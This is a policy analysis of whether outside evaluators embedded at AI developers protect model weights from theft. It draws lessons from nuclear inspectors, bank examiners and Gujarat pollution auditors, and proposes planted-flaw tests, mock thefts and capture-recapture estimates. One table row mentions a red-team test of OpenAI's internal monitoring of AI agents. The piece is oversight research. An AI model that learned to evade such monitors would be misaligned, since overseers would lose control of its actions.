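California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is the law most directly relevant to Anthropic and OpenAI. It bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform directors of the reports at least quarterly.

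Weak security can qualify as either a catastrophic risk or a violation of the Act. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. An employee might struggle to show that a shared password creates such a risk. A violation is often easier to show, because large developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders, and must follow what they publish. If a company claims that only a few people can copy its weights and an engineer knows that hundreds can, she has a violation to report.

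The Act covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Security staff who guard the weights probably qualify, but a product engineer who discovers an exposed server may not. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law, but poor security isn't always illegal. Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models.

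The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fit security reports better. It would protect people who report security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, whether or not the lapse broke a law. The bill does not appear to have been enacted.

No American law in force clearly protects an employee who takes a security problem to an embedded evaluator. California's Act covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate or fix the problem. Federal trade-secret law gives immunity for confidential disclosures made to government officials or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. METR is neither a government body nor a lawyer. Its evaluators are not the developer's employees, so they probably have no protection under California's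 Act themselves. An Anthropic engineer who tells METR about a forgotten copy of the weights therefore depends mainly on Anthropic's own promise that staff may share such information.

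## Inspectors at nuclear plants, banks and factories

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses American nuclear plants, stations inspectors at them. Part of the inspectors' job is to hear employees' concerns, so an engineer who discovers a security problem can report it to an outsider on site. Federal law protects nuclear workers who report to the NRC, but it does not clearly protect engineers at AI developers who report to METR.

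Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, as Jacob Krell points out in Global Security Mag. Nuclear plants, banks and factories have had inspectors for decades, long enough for researchers to measure some of their effects.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The NRC began stationing inspectors permanently at nuclear plants in 1978. Before that, they worked from regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time at the plants, much of it reading records. Each plant now has at least two resident inspectors, and the NRC has about 150 in all, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. They read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and check that plant staff have fixed the problems they recorded. They do some of these inspections at weekends or outside normal hours.

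The residents' access resembles what Anthropic has given METR. The regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, requires "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". The plant must also provide a rent-free office where nobody can watch or overhear the inspector, and its staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. Anthropic does not appear to have announced a similar ban on warnings.

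The main difference is enforcement power. A resident inspector who finds a serious problem tells the plant's operators and the NRC's managers. The NRC can then fine the owner, change or revoke its licence, or order it to shut the plant down. METR can only tell Anthropic and, within limits, the public.

It is hard to measure how much resident inspectors add to safety because every operating plant has them, which leaves no comparison group. Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*, quotes an NRC employee who said that inspectors had made significant safety findings the plants had missed. The employee was anonymous and the agency was facing cuts, but the claim is believable.

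The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* says that changes adopted in March 2026 helped to reduce routine inspection hours by 38%, but left two resident inspectors at each plant and gave them some of the work of visiting specialists. Cost is part of the reason, since residents don't have to travel.

According to an early NRC report on the programme, plant owners generally believed that resident inspectors could make the public more willing to accept nuclear power. This gave owners a reason to welcome inspectors whether or not the inspections found anything, which is the third hypothesis applied to another industry. The report also recorded concerns in Congress that a resident inspector might lack the technical breadth to oversee a whole plant and might become less objective through frequent contact with its staff.

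### What the residents at Davis-Besse missed

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cracked tubes had leaked water containing boric acid, which had corroded through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining still held the water in. It was less than a third of an inch thick and was not designed to withstand the pressure. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the reactor core would probably have melted.

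GAO concluded in 2004 that the corrosion had probably continued for several years. The residents had seen signs of it, including boric acid on the lid and clogging the air monitors. But they did not know these signs could be serious, so they did not fully report them to colleagues who might have understood. NRC officials told GAO that better reporting might have changed nothing, because the agency would have acted only on what it considered a significant safety concern.

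The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the agency, the plant and the industry could have prevented the damage. Some NRC staff knew of tests in which leaking boric acid corroded steel at about four inches a year. At that rate, the acid would get through the lid in about 20 months. Nobody combined the resident inspectors' observations with the knowledge of others at the agency who could have interpreted them. The NRC also rated the plant's owner a good performer, so it inspected the plant less.

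The NRC's power to compel an inspection led to the discovery after years of daily presence at the plant had failed to, although the agency used that power late. After finding cracked tubes at another plant, the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of 2001 or justify waiting. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait until the end of March. The NRC drafted a shutdown order, then compromised on mid-February, and workers found the hole during the inspection and repairs that followed.

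An evaluator at an AI developer could easily make the same mistake as the residents. Someone trained to study misaligned models might read a log containing traces of an intruder and see nothing unusual. METR's staff overlooked the warnings of the key theft in March 2026.

### Mock attacks

The NRC uses force-on-force exercises, rather than its resident inspectors' judgment, to test whether a plant's guards could stop an attack. A mock attacking force tries to reach and "destroy" enough equipment to damage the reactor. These exercises are the nuclear industry's closest equivalent to RAND's staged attempts to steal model weights.

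Each plant has an inspection every three years. According to an NRC description of the programme, inspectors first spend a week at the plant, where they tour the site, study the defence plan and rehearse attacks on a model of the site. They use what they learn to write the attack scenarios, with advice from US special forces. The attackers then have about two weeks to rehearse, while the plant's staff prepare the exercise and can object to anything they consider unrealistic. In the second week on site, the attackers carry out the scenarios with laser equipment and blank ammunition against one team of guards, while a second team protects the real plant.

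In 2025 the NRC conducted 33 exercises in 18 inspections, one of them at a fuel factory, according to its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. The guards succeeded in 30 exercises, had a marginal result in one and failed in two, a failure rate of about 6%. They failed eight exercises from 2018 to 2025, and never more than two in a year.

Guards did much worse in the 1990s. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that mock attackers succeeded at 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998, or 47%, even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and has campaigned for stricter nuclear security for more than 20 years, but he agrees that performance has improved greatly.

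The two failure rates are not directly comparable, because one counts plants and the other counts exercises, and the NRC redesigned the programme after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The agency also began to assume a larger attacking force, which should have made the tests harder. Repeated testing probably caused some of the improvement, but the plants faced new security requirements in the same period, so nobody can say how much.

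NRC staff say the exercises still expose weaknesses that are hard to see in security plans and other documents. Every plant where guards failed in 2025 also had resident inspectors or regular visits from security inspectors, but these did not prevent the failure, which only came to light in a mock attack.

Each time mock attackers have beaten the guards since 2018, the NRC has rated the failure as a finding of very low security significance. The ratings alone don't show that the guards lost, so anyone judging security from inspection reports also needs the test results.

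The NRC's inspectors made 61 security findings at power plants in 2025. Of these, 41 came from 26 inspections of cybersecurity, which is closer to the protection of model weights, and only three came from 53 inspections of access control. The agency expects the number of cybersecurity findings to fall as the plants' programmes mature. But inspectors who look specifically at computer security are still finding many flaws, which is a reason to doubt that generalists at an AI developer would find the same flaws in passing.

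### Handing the test to the plants

In April 2026, the NRC decided to stop running the exercises itself. According to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the agency will run them for one more three-year cycle and then watch each plant conduct a single exercise. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the agency's staff had recommended a milder change, with two exercises per inspection and a larger role for plants in writing the scenarios.

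The NRC's own exercises guard against conflicts of interest by using an independent attacking force, standard equipment and scenarios written by the agency. The NRC acknowledges that it uses none of these safeguards when it observes a plant's own exercise. The attacking force is still not fully independent, even in the NRC's exercises, because industry bodies manage the teams. Government inspectors and military advisers supervise the teams, which matters most when the attackers' employer would prefer them to lose.

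The NRC argues that plants have performed well for years and that it can inspect more efficiently. Its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) estimates that security inspections will need about half their former resources. Lyman objects that owners who run their own exercises have many ways to help the guards win, and that the industry has wanted this change since the 1990s. His argument is stronger on the test results. Good results from independent tests don't show how plants will do once the tests are no longer independent, and a rise in the success rate after 2028 could just mean that the mock attacks have become easier.

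AI developers already control their own security tests, an arrangement the NRC is moving towards. They choose who attacks their systems, set the limits and decide what to publish. An embedded evaluator who watches such a test can check that the company ran it as described, but she cannot make it hard unless she also has a say in its design.

### Bank examiners

Bank examiners have far more power than METR and, at the biggest banks, far more people. They can demand documents, lower a bank's official rating, order it to correct problems and restrict its business. In May 2012, The New York Times reported that about 40 examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and 70 staff from another federal regulator were working inside JPMorgan Chase. None of them was stationed in the unit whose trades eventually lost the bank about $6.2 billion. As Krell says, six evaluators are few for a large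 AI developer, but even a hundred would not guarantee that anyone was watching the department where a problem arose.

The effect of supervision is hard to measure because supervisors concentrate on large, complicated and risky banks. A simple comparison would show that closely watched banks are riskier, even if supervision made every one of them safer. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) avoids this problem by using differences between Federal Reserve districts. Each of the 12 regional Federal Reserve Banks uses its own staff to supervise the banks based in its district, and gives the largest ones extra attention. A bank that ranks third by size in a district of small banks may therefore get more attention than an equally large bank that ranks fifteenth in a district of very large ones.

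The researchers confirmed the difference using supervisors' time records. In an early version of the study, summarised by Liberty Street Economics (2016), the five largest banks in a district received 15% to 50% more supervisory hours than similar banks outside the top five. The published study matched top-ranked banks with similar banks elsewhere and found that those with more attention held less risky loans, had more stable results and suffered less in downturns, but did not grow more slowly or earn less. In a summary of the research, Hirtle added that their shares were less risky but brought lower returns, so shareholders may have paid for the extra safety.

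This study is some of the best evidence that attention from outsiders changes what a company does. But it compared more supervision with less, and its figures for supervisors' hours do not separate out time spent in the bank's offices. The supervisors could also force a bank to act, so the result is a poor guide to what evaluators without such powers would achieve. The researchers measured risk and performance because bank failures are too rare to compare, according to slides from the New York Fed. Anyone who studies the theft of model weights will have the same problem and need similar substitutes.

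*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) studies a sudden loss of examiners. In 1983, the regional office that supervised savings and loan associations in Texas and four neighbouring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of its supervisory staff did not move with it, and the office carried out far fewer examinations until it hired replacements. The lenders in that district then took more risk than similar lenders elsewhere, and their failures became more costly.

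The cause of the change is unusually clear because the office did not move in response to anything the lenders had done. The case also shows the risk of depending on a few people. If METR withdrew its six evaluators from Anthropic, or could not replace those who left, any benefit of their presence might disappear quickly, even if the company's public statements about independent evaluation stayed the same.

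### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day. In its *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the Federal Reserve acknowledged that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and that when they found problems, they did not do enough to make sure the bank fixed them quickly.

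When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings about its safety and soundness, roughly three times the average for similar banks. Examiners had noticed weaknesses in its handling of interest rate risk several years in a row, and rising rates later caused heavy losses on its bonds. The examiners were preparing to lower its rating on this risk when it collapsed.

The hole at Davis-Besse grew because nobody recognised the warning signs, but Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors recognised and recorded many of the signs at the bank and had the legal power to require the bank to fix the problems. Counting their findings would have made the supervision look vigorous, even though the 31 open findings were evidence of what had gone wrong. This is another reason to judge embedded evaluators by how quickly flaws are repaired rather than by how many they find.

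METR would be in a weaker position than the bank's supervisors were. If Anthropic agreed to limit access to its weights and then postponed the work for a year, METR could only complain to managers and perhaps mention the delay in a report.

### Inspectors who grow too close

Capture occurs when inspectors adopt the interests or outlook of the people they inspect, and it can happen without a bribe. An inspector who eats lunch with the same engineers for years may come to see their shortcuts as normal, or may avoid confronting people she likes.

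To reduce this risk, the NRC limits its resident inspectors' postings and private lives. They may stay at one plant for no more than seven years, must tell their managers about existing relationships with plant staff, and should avoid social events that plant employees take part in. Anthropic and METR do not appear to have announced a time limit for the team at Anthropic. Seven years would be very long in an industry where a model can go out of date in months.

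The evidence from banking is mixed. After the financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described staff who deferred to the banks and hesitated to speak up inside their own organisation. Beim relied largely on interviews, which can reveal a culture but not measure the harm it did.

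*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) provides a more rigorous test. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many American banks on a fixed schedule, so the study could compare how the two groups rated the same bank. Federal examiners lowered ratings about twice as often as state examiners. The study found no support for the idea that state examiners were more lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. It attributed their leniency mainly to concern for the local economy, and partly to their having fewer resources.

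An evaluator at an AI developer may be lenient for equally respectable reasons. She may believe that the company is more careful than its competitors, or she may worry, as METR's visitors to OpenAI did, that a harsh report would make other developers refuse access.

Brundage and colleagues recommend several protections against this kind of pressure. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and wait for a period before joining a company they had audited, and company staff would wait before becoming auditors. Standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping for a sympathetic auditor. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Rotating evaluators would also help, but each new evaluator at an AI developer is another person who leaves with knowledge of the company's methods and defences.

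### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The clearest evidence on how to organise independent checks comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Each large polluter there had to choose and pay a private auditor, who visited the factory, measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator. The auditor could not order the factory to do anything, but the regulator could close factories that polluted too much.

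Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half stayed under the existing system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent other people to repeat a random sample of the measurements soon after the audit.
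- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

The existing system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Their readings clustered just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied.

The factories' pollution also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with factories under the old rules. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, this would move a factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The improvement was modest, but the reform gave the factories no new equipment or stricter limits. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report.

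Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the factories with the new rules but still made the others look better than they were, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest people with honest ones. This is a reason to worry about relying on the good character of evaluators at an AI developer.

Both groups of factories had auditors on the premises, so presence alone cannot explain the difference. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Duflo and several of the same colleagues, reports a companion experiment that tested presence more directly. The state regulator inspected a random group of factories more often. These factories were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited, but their average pollution did not fall significantly. The regulator was also no more likely to find extreme polluters or impose costly penalties. Inspectors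 had already been using their judgement to concentrate their regular visits on the factories they suspected most.

### Which features made the difference

The 2013 experiment changed several rules at once, so it cannot show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements mattered most. They probably reinforced one another. Auditors who do not depend on the factory for future work have less reason to lie, and the prospect of repeat measurements gives them more reason to be careful.

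The table compares these features with the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI. The last column covers only what the companies and evaluators have made public.

| Feature | Nuclear residents | Bank examiners | Reformed Gujarat audits | AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous presence | Yes | At the largest banks | No, periodic visits | METR at Anthropic; fixed periods for some assessors at OpenAI |
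| Power to compel repairs | Yes, through the NRC | Yes | Not the auditor, but the regulator | None |
| Independent choice of inspector | Yes | Yes | Yes, at random | No, the developer agrees to each one |
| Independent pay | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a central pool | METR takes no payment; Anthropic pays for Faculty |
| Surprise | Yes | Limited | Yes, for the repeat measurements | Not announced |
| Repeat checks | Residents check repairs | Yes, but weak at Silicon Valley Bank | Yes, a random sample | No regular system announced |

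AI developers do best at giving inspectors a presence inside the company, which is the safeguard with the weakest evidence behind it. Anthropic gives METR more continuous access than any Gujarat auditor had, but most of the features that made those auditors honest are missing.

An inspector's pay can be independent of a company even when the company provides the money. American nuclear plants pay most of the NRC's budget through fees, but a plant cannot choose its inspector or cut her salary after a bad report. AI developers could likewise pay into a common fund that assigned evaluators to them. This would remove the awkwardness of Anthropic's contract with Accenture, but METR would still depend on developers for access and tokens.

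Surprise and repeat checks would take little extra work. Suppose METR examines 40 sensitive systems in a year and reports that all of them have proper access controls. A second organisation could choose four at random, arrive without notice and repeat the work. If METR had missed serious flaws in ten of the 40, the second team would have about a 70% chance of picking at least one flawed system. The prospect of that visit would give METR a reason to be thorough and make it harder for the company to tidy up only the systems it expected METR to see.

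An inspector's power to compel repairs is the hardest feature to reproduce by agreement. A developer could promise to fix serious flaws by a deadline and let the evaluator tell the board or a regulator if it missed the deadline. But such a promise is weakest when a repair is expensive or would delay a product. Private auditors in Gujarat didn't need enforcement powers because an honest report went to a regulator that could close the factory. METR's reports go to the developer, which can ignore them, and to the public, which may not see the details.

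### Where the comparison fails

Most of these inspectors watch for accidents, bad loans or pollution. Physical faults such as corrosion and leaks do not adapt to inspections, but a spy who wants to steal a model's weights will study the evaluators' routine and work around it. Methods that reliably find carelessness may therefore fail against theft, even when they include all the features that worked in Gujarat.

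The mock attacks at nuclear plants involve an intelligent opponent, but a weaker one than the attackers in RAND's higher security levels. The guards must stop an attacking force with specified numbers, weapons and tactics. Federal regulations do not require plants to defend against attacks by foreign governments and leave that task to the military. An AI developer cannot leave it to the military to stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking in through its network. Even a perfect record in exercises like the NRC's would be little evidence of how well a developer could resist such a service.

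The small number of companies is another obstacle. Hirtle and her colleagues could compare many banks, and the Gujarat experiment had hundreds of factories, but only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, and they change their systems constantly. A study that randomly assigned evaluators to half of these companies could detect only an enormous effect.

The secrets that inspectors learn also differ. A competitor might gain more from an AI developer's training methods than from a list of a bank's loans. A federal bank examiner who discloses what she learned in an examination can face criminal charges, while METR's evaluators are bound mainly by contracts and trade-secret law. The studies of banks and factories measured the benefits of inspection and did not have to account for harm from such leaks.

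The nearest parallel to stealing model weights is the theft of nuclear material. Two American fuel factories hold highly enriched uranium, and the NRC requires them to guard against theft as well as sabotage. In 2025 it carried out six security inspections there and recorded three minor violations, all concerning access control. The factories also keep detailed accounts of their uranium, so a stock check should reveal any that is missing. A similar check would not reveal the theft of model weights, because copying them leaves the original files in place.

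## Which evidence would show that presence protects

Counting known thefts of model weights won't show whether embedded evaluators make a developer safer. The numbers would stay too small for decades, and a developer learns of a theft only if it notices the copying or the copy turns up elsewhere. The evaluators would also change which thefts get counted. Developers can get better evidence within a year or two by attacking their own defences and recording what happens to the flaws they find.

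### Why breach counts won't settle it

Suppose five developers host embedded evaluators for two years and none of them discovers a theft of model weights. That is ten company-years without a known theft. By the statistical rule of three, if something has not happened in n trials, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n, which here is 0.3 thefts per company per year. At that rate, ten company-years would pass without a theft about 5% of the time (e^−3 ≈ 0.05), and 5% is the usual threshold for ruling a rate out. The record is therefore compatible with each developer having its weights stolen about once every three years. Lowering the upper limit to 1% a year would take 300 company-years without a theft.

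This also assumes that the developers discover every theft. If they discover only half, the upper limit doubles to 0.6 a year.

Comparing developers with and without evaluators is harder still. Suppose evaluators halve the yearly risk of theft, from 10% to 5%, which would be an enormous benefit. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none (5% significance). The number of company-years they would need in each group is roughly:

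n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The first bracket reflects the chosen significance level and power, the second reflects how much the results vary by chance, and the last reflects the size of the effect. If three of the six companies that signed the White House Accord hosted evaluators and three did not, the study would have to run for more than 140 years. Detecting a cut from 10% to 9%, which is probably more realistic, would take about 13,500 company-years in each group.

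The number of recorded intrusions can also rise while the true number falls. Suppose a developer suffers eight intrusions a year and notices two of them. After evaluators arrive, intrusions fall to four, and better logging lets the company notice three. Recorded intrusions have risen by 50%, although the true number has halved. Larkfield had the same problem when it discovered the old contractor's account.

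The companies also decide what information reaches the public, as Freedman and Hadfield complain. A developer with evaluators on site may find it harder to withhold information, which would again make it look worse than a secretive competitor.

### Planted flaws and mock thefts

A developer can stage a rare event instead of waiting for one. In a planted test, someone who is neither on the security team nor an evaluator hides harmless flaws in the company's systems and keeps a sealed list of them. The flaws might include an account in a departed contractor's name that can open a folder of meaningless files labelled as weights, or a log that has stopped recording. After 60 days, the planter opens the list and counts how many flaws people have reported.

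In a mock theft, a tester with an ordinary researcher's account tries to copy a dummy file the size of a real model's weights out of the company. The test measures how much of the file gets out before anyone intervenes. RAND expects mock thefts at SL4. Force-on-force exercises at nuclear plants have exposed weaknesses that on-site inspectors did not prevent.

Planted tests need far fewer observations than a study of real thefts because the success rates are not tiny, and the company can choose how many tests to run. Suppose staff alone catch 40% of planted flaws, and staff with evaluators catch 70%. Detecting that difference with the same power and significance takes about 42 flaws in each group. A large developer could plant that many in a year or two. The flaws must be independent of one another, because if a single software alert reveals all 42, they provide little more evidence than one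 flaw.

A clearly higher catch rate for planted flaws where evaluators work would be good evidence that presence protects. The evidence would be stronger if staff there also caught more flaws of kinds the evaluators had never mentioned, because that improvement might outlast the evaluators' stay. Equal catch rates would be evidence against protection, at least for the kinds of flaws that were planted.

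The same method can test whether presence adds risk. Testers could start half of the mock thefts from an evaluator's account and half from a researcher's. If the thefts from evaluators' accounts got further, the company would have direct evidence that its visitors had opened a new route. Testers should also try the accounts of evaluators who have left, since access that outlasts an evaluation is one of the seven risks Hurel and colleagues list.

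The result of a planted test depends on who designs it. Managers who want a good result can plant flaws that are easy to find, and even an honest designer is less inventive than a foreign intelligence service. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures instead of validating ones the company preselected, and to protect their criteria against gaming. By the same reasoning, neither management nor the people being tested should choose the planted flaws.

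### Following a flaw to its repair

Finding a flaw protects people only once someone repairs it, and the usual measure of repairs, average repair time, is easy to misread. Suppose a developer learns of ten serious flaws, repairs six of them in ten days each, and leaves four open for a year. Its average repair time is ten days, because the four open flaws have no repair time. A better measure is the share of serious flaws repaired within 30 days of the first report, because it also counts the flaws left open. Here that share is 60%. The 30 days should start when the evaluator tells an engineer about the flaw, not when a manager opens a ticket.

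If that share rises among flaws of similar seriousness after evaluators arrive, the evaluators are probably helping. The case is stronger if flaws that staff found themselves also get fixed faster, because a company might prioritize the evaluators' reports and let everything else wait. A long list of findings that stay open is evidence against protection, as it was at Silicon Valley Bank.

Someone other than the engineer who made the repair should then repeat the original attack and try a few variations, because a repair that stops one exact attack may not stop similar ones. The repair would count as protection if the variations also failed, and still failed six months later, after engineers had changed the surrounding software. A flaw that returns or appears in the next system suggests that the company fixed a symptom rather than the cause.

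### Arriving unannounced

An evaluator who can choose when to inspect can easily compare a developer's stated policy with its logs. Suppose the policy requires two people to approve every copy of the weights. The evaluator arrives without notice, draws entries at random from the storage system's own log, and asks to see the second approval for each. A single missing approval proves that staff do not always follow the policy.

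A clean sample is weaker evidence. If all 60 sampled entries have a second approval, then by the rule of three up to 5% of all entries could still lack one (3/60, at 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to 1% requires 300 clean entries, and a thief may need only one unapproved copy. A computer can check every entry just as easily, so the evaluator's time is better spent making sure that the log covers every place where the weights are stored.

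Surprise checks can show whether the evaluators' presence improves security or only changes what outsiders see. If the logs match the policy when the company expects a visit but not otherwise, the visits have changed little beyond what the company shows people. If each surprise check finds fewer mismatches, including in systems the evaluators have never visited, the company has probably become more careful overall.

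### Starting at different dates

Even good results from these tests would be hard to attribute to presence. Anthropic began a large security effort of its own in April 2026, six months before METR's team arrived. If Anthropic's results had improved that winter, nobody could have said how much of the improvement was due to METR.

A developer could solve much of this by introducing evaluators to different units at different dates, in random order. Suppose it has six units that handle weights, training data or test environments. Evaluators start in two units in January, two more in May and the last two in September, while testers plant flaws in all six throughout the year. By the end of April, the share of planted flaws caught has risen from 40% to 65% in the first two units and from 40% to 50% in the other four. Something other than the evaluators presumably caused the ten-point rise in those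 four, so about 15 of the 25 points in the first two could be due to the evaluators.

With only two units, chance could produce such a gap once, but it is much less likely to produce a similar jump again in May and in September, each time in the units where evaluators have just arrived. If all six units improve together, the cause is probably a company-wide programme. Engineers in the waiting units may also pick up advice from colleagues who already have evaluators, so the method tends to understate the benefit of evaluators whose advice spreads easily between units.

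No developer appears to have announced a plan of this kind. It would require little beyond the planted tests, because a team of six cannot start everywhere at once anyway.

### Criticism that leads to a change

Outsiders can see these results only if somebody publishes them. They can look for an evaluator's published criticism, then a dated change, then someone else's confirmation that the change works.

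METR's criticism of Anthropic's February risk report shows that an evaluator can criticise a developer, although the criticism concerned automated research and not security. A critical report that leads to no change is evidence that the evaluator is independent, but it counts against the claim that her presence protects. A series of only favourable reports is harder to interpret, because the company's security may be excellent, the evaluator may be reluctant to criticise, or the contract may let the company block unfavourable reports.

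### How many flaws nobody has found

When evaluators report a dozen flaws, we still don't know how many remain. Biologists similarly can't count every fish in a lake, so they estimate the total with a method called capture and recapture. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch are marked, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish.

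Suppose a developer's own staff search its systems and find 20 flaws. Observers search the same systems separately and find 12, of which 8 are also on the staff's list. The staff therefore found two thirds of the observers' flaws (8/12). If the observers' 12 are a fair sample of all the flaws, the staff found about two thirds of the total, which makes the total about 30:

20 × 12 ÷ 8 = 30

The two teams have found 24 different flaws (20 + 12 − 8), so about 6 remain unfound. This estimate is imprecise because the numbers are so small. A rough 95% range for the total is 24 to about 37, so anywhere from 0 to 13 flaws could remain. The observers' contribution is more certain, since they found four flaws that the staff had missed.

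The calculation assumes that the teams work independently, but embedded evaluators usually don't, because they are embedded so that they can talk to staff. Suppose the observers found three of the eight shared flaws only because a staff member told them where to look. Without those tips, the observers would have found nine flaws, five of them shared, and the estimated total would have been 36 (20 × 9 ÷ 5). The two teams would still have found 24 different flaws between them, so the estimated number still undiscovered would have been 12 instead of 6.

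Shared leads therefore make a company look safer than it is. So does anything else that draws both teams to the same flaws, such as using the same scanning software or some flaws being much easier to find than others. Flaws that neither team has the skill to find do not show up in the overlap, and these are the ones a state attacker would use. If the observers instead deliberately look where the staff have not, the overlap shrinks and the estimate comes out too high.

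A company can reduce the bias by having the observers finish a first search before they see the staff's list or hear any tips, and by recording where each lead came from. Even then, the result is best read as a minimum. It is still useful, because reporting that 24 flaws were found and an estimated six or more remain is much more informative than reporting only that 24 were found and fixed.

### Signs of mere appearance

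All of these tests need the company's cooperation and take at least several months. An outsider who wants to judge today whether an evaluator's presence is likely to affect security has to look at the terms of that presence instead. Four signs suggest that the evaluator's presence changes only what people believe about security.

Most tellingly, none of the seven published mandates at Anthropic and OpenAI mentions protecting weights from theft, although Brundage and colleagues make information security, including model theft, one of the four risk categories an audit should cover.

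The company may also pick the people the evaluator can interview. OpenAI does this for Apollo and approves the staff who talk to Transluce. It may have good reasons, but this removes much of the advantage of being inside, since a remote reviewer could interview the same people by video.

Readers can easily check whether an evaluator has published the limits on her work. She should say what she asked for and did not get, what the company removed from her report, and which systems she never examined. If a report on a company with valuable secrets lacks this list, the evaluator probably still faced limits. METR discloses such limits well in its report on OpenAI's agents and its November assessment of Anthropic.

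Finally, a bad finding should have consequences. After a damning report, a nuclear plant might have to shut down or a factory in Gujarat might have to close. Nothing in the published terms at Anthropic and OpenAI appears to oblige either company to act on such a report, although embarrassment can be a strong incentive for a company that sells itself as careful.

An evaluator may still be useful despite these signs. She may notice an open server and have it closed, whatever her contract covers. But outsiders would have no way of knowing, and a report from her would give them no reason to believe that the weights are safer.

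### The cases against the tests

The table applies these tests and signs to the main cases. "None published" means that the companies and evaluators have not reported any, though some may exist.

| Case | Was there a test attack or a surprise check? | Repair and retest | Signs of mere appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | A three-week test in March 2026; none published since October | Some weaknesses fixed; no retest published | Theft of weights not named in its brief; no power to compel repairs |
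| METR's visit to OpenAI | No, it examined a real incident | Outside its scope | Safeguards and extent of the compromise excluded; OpenAI supplied the records |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Yes, on internal monitoring | OpenAI reports patches; the researchers had not verified them | Covers monitoring of AI agents, not theft by people |
| OpenAI's four assessors | None published | None published | Theft not in the mandates; OpenAI selects or approves interviewees for two of them |
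| CAISI and ChatGPT Agent | Yes, on the product | Fixed in one business day; no retest reported | Weights not covered |
| AISI and OpenAI's safeguards | Yes, for three months | Repaired and retested in rounds | Weights not covered |
| Wiz and DeepSeek | Yes, a scan from outside | Closed promptly; no retest reported | None, since DeepSeek did not set the terms |
| Irregular's test environments | No, nobody checked the open connection | New rules at Anthropic; no published checks on partners | An independent specialist was present, but nobody appears to have had the job of checking |
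| Linwei Ding at Google | None on record | Not applicable | No outside observers; monitoring existed but missed him for 587 days |
| Nuclear plants | Yes, mock attacks every three years | The NRC can order repairs | Few, until the plants run their own exercises |
| Silicon Valley Bank | None on record | 31 findings open when it failed | Findings without prompt consequences |
| Gujarat after the reform | Yes, random repeat measurements | Pollution fell modestly | Few; the regulator could close factories |

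AISI's work with OpenAI comes closest to what an AI developer should do, because the same testers came back after each repair. But it concerned misuse of the models, and AISI was not based at OpenAI. Among the cases with people on site, METR and Redwood's test has the most useful design. To complete it, someone would only need to run the same attacks on the patched system and publish whether they still work.

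None of the cases at AI developers includes a published mock theft of model weights, with or without evaluators, so there is no baseline for measuring any improvement evaluators bring.

### What the audit laws will reveal

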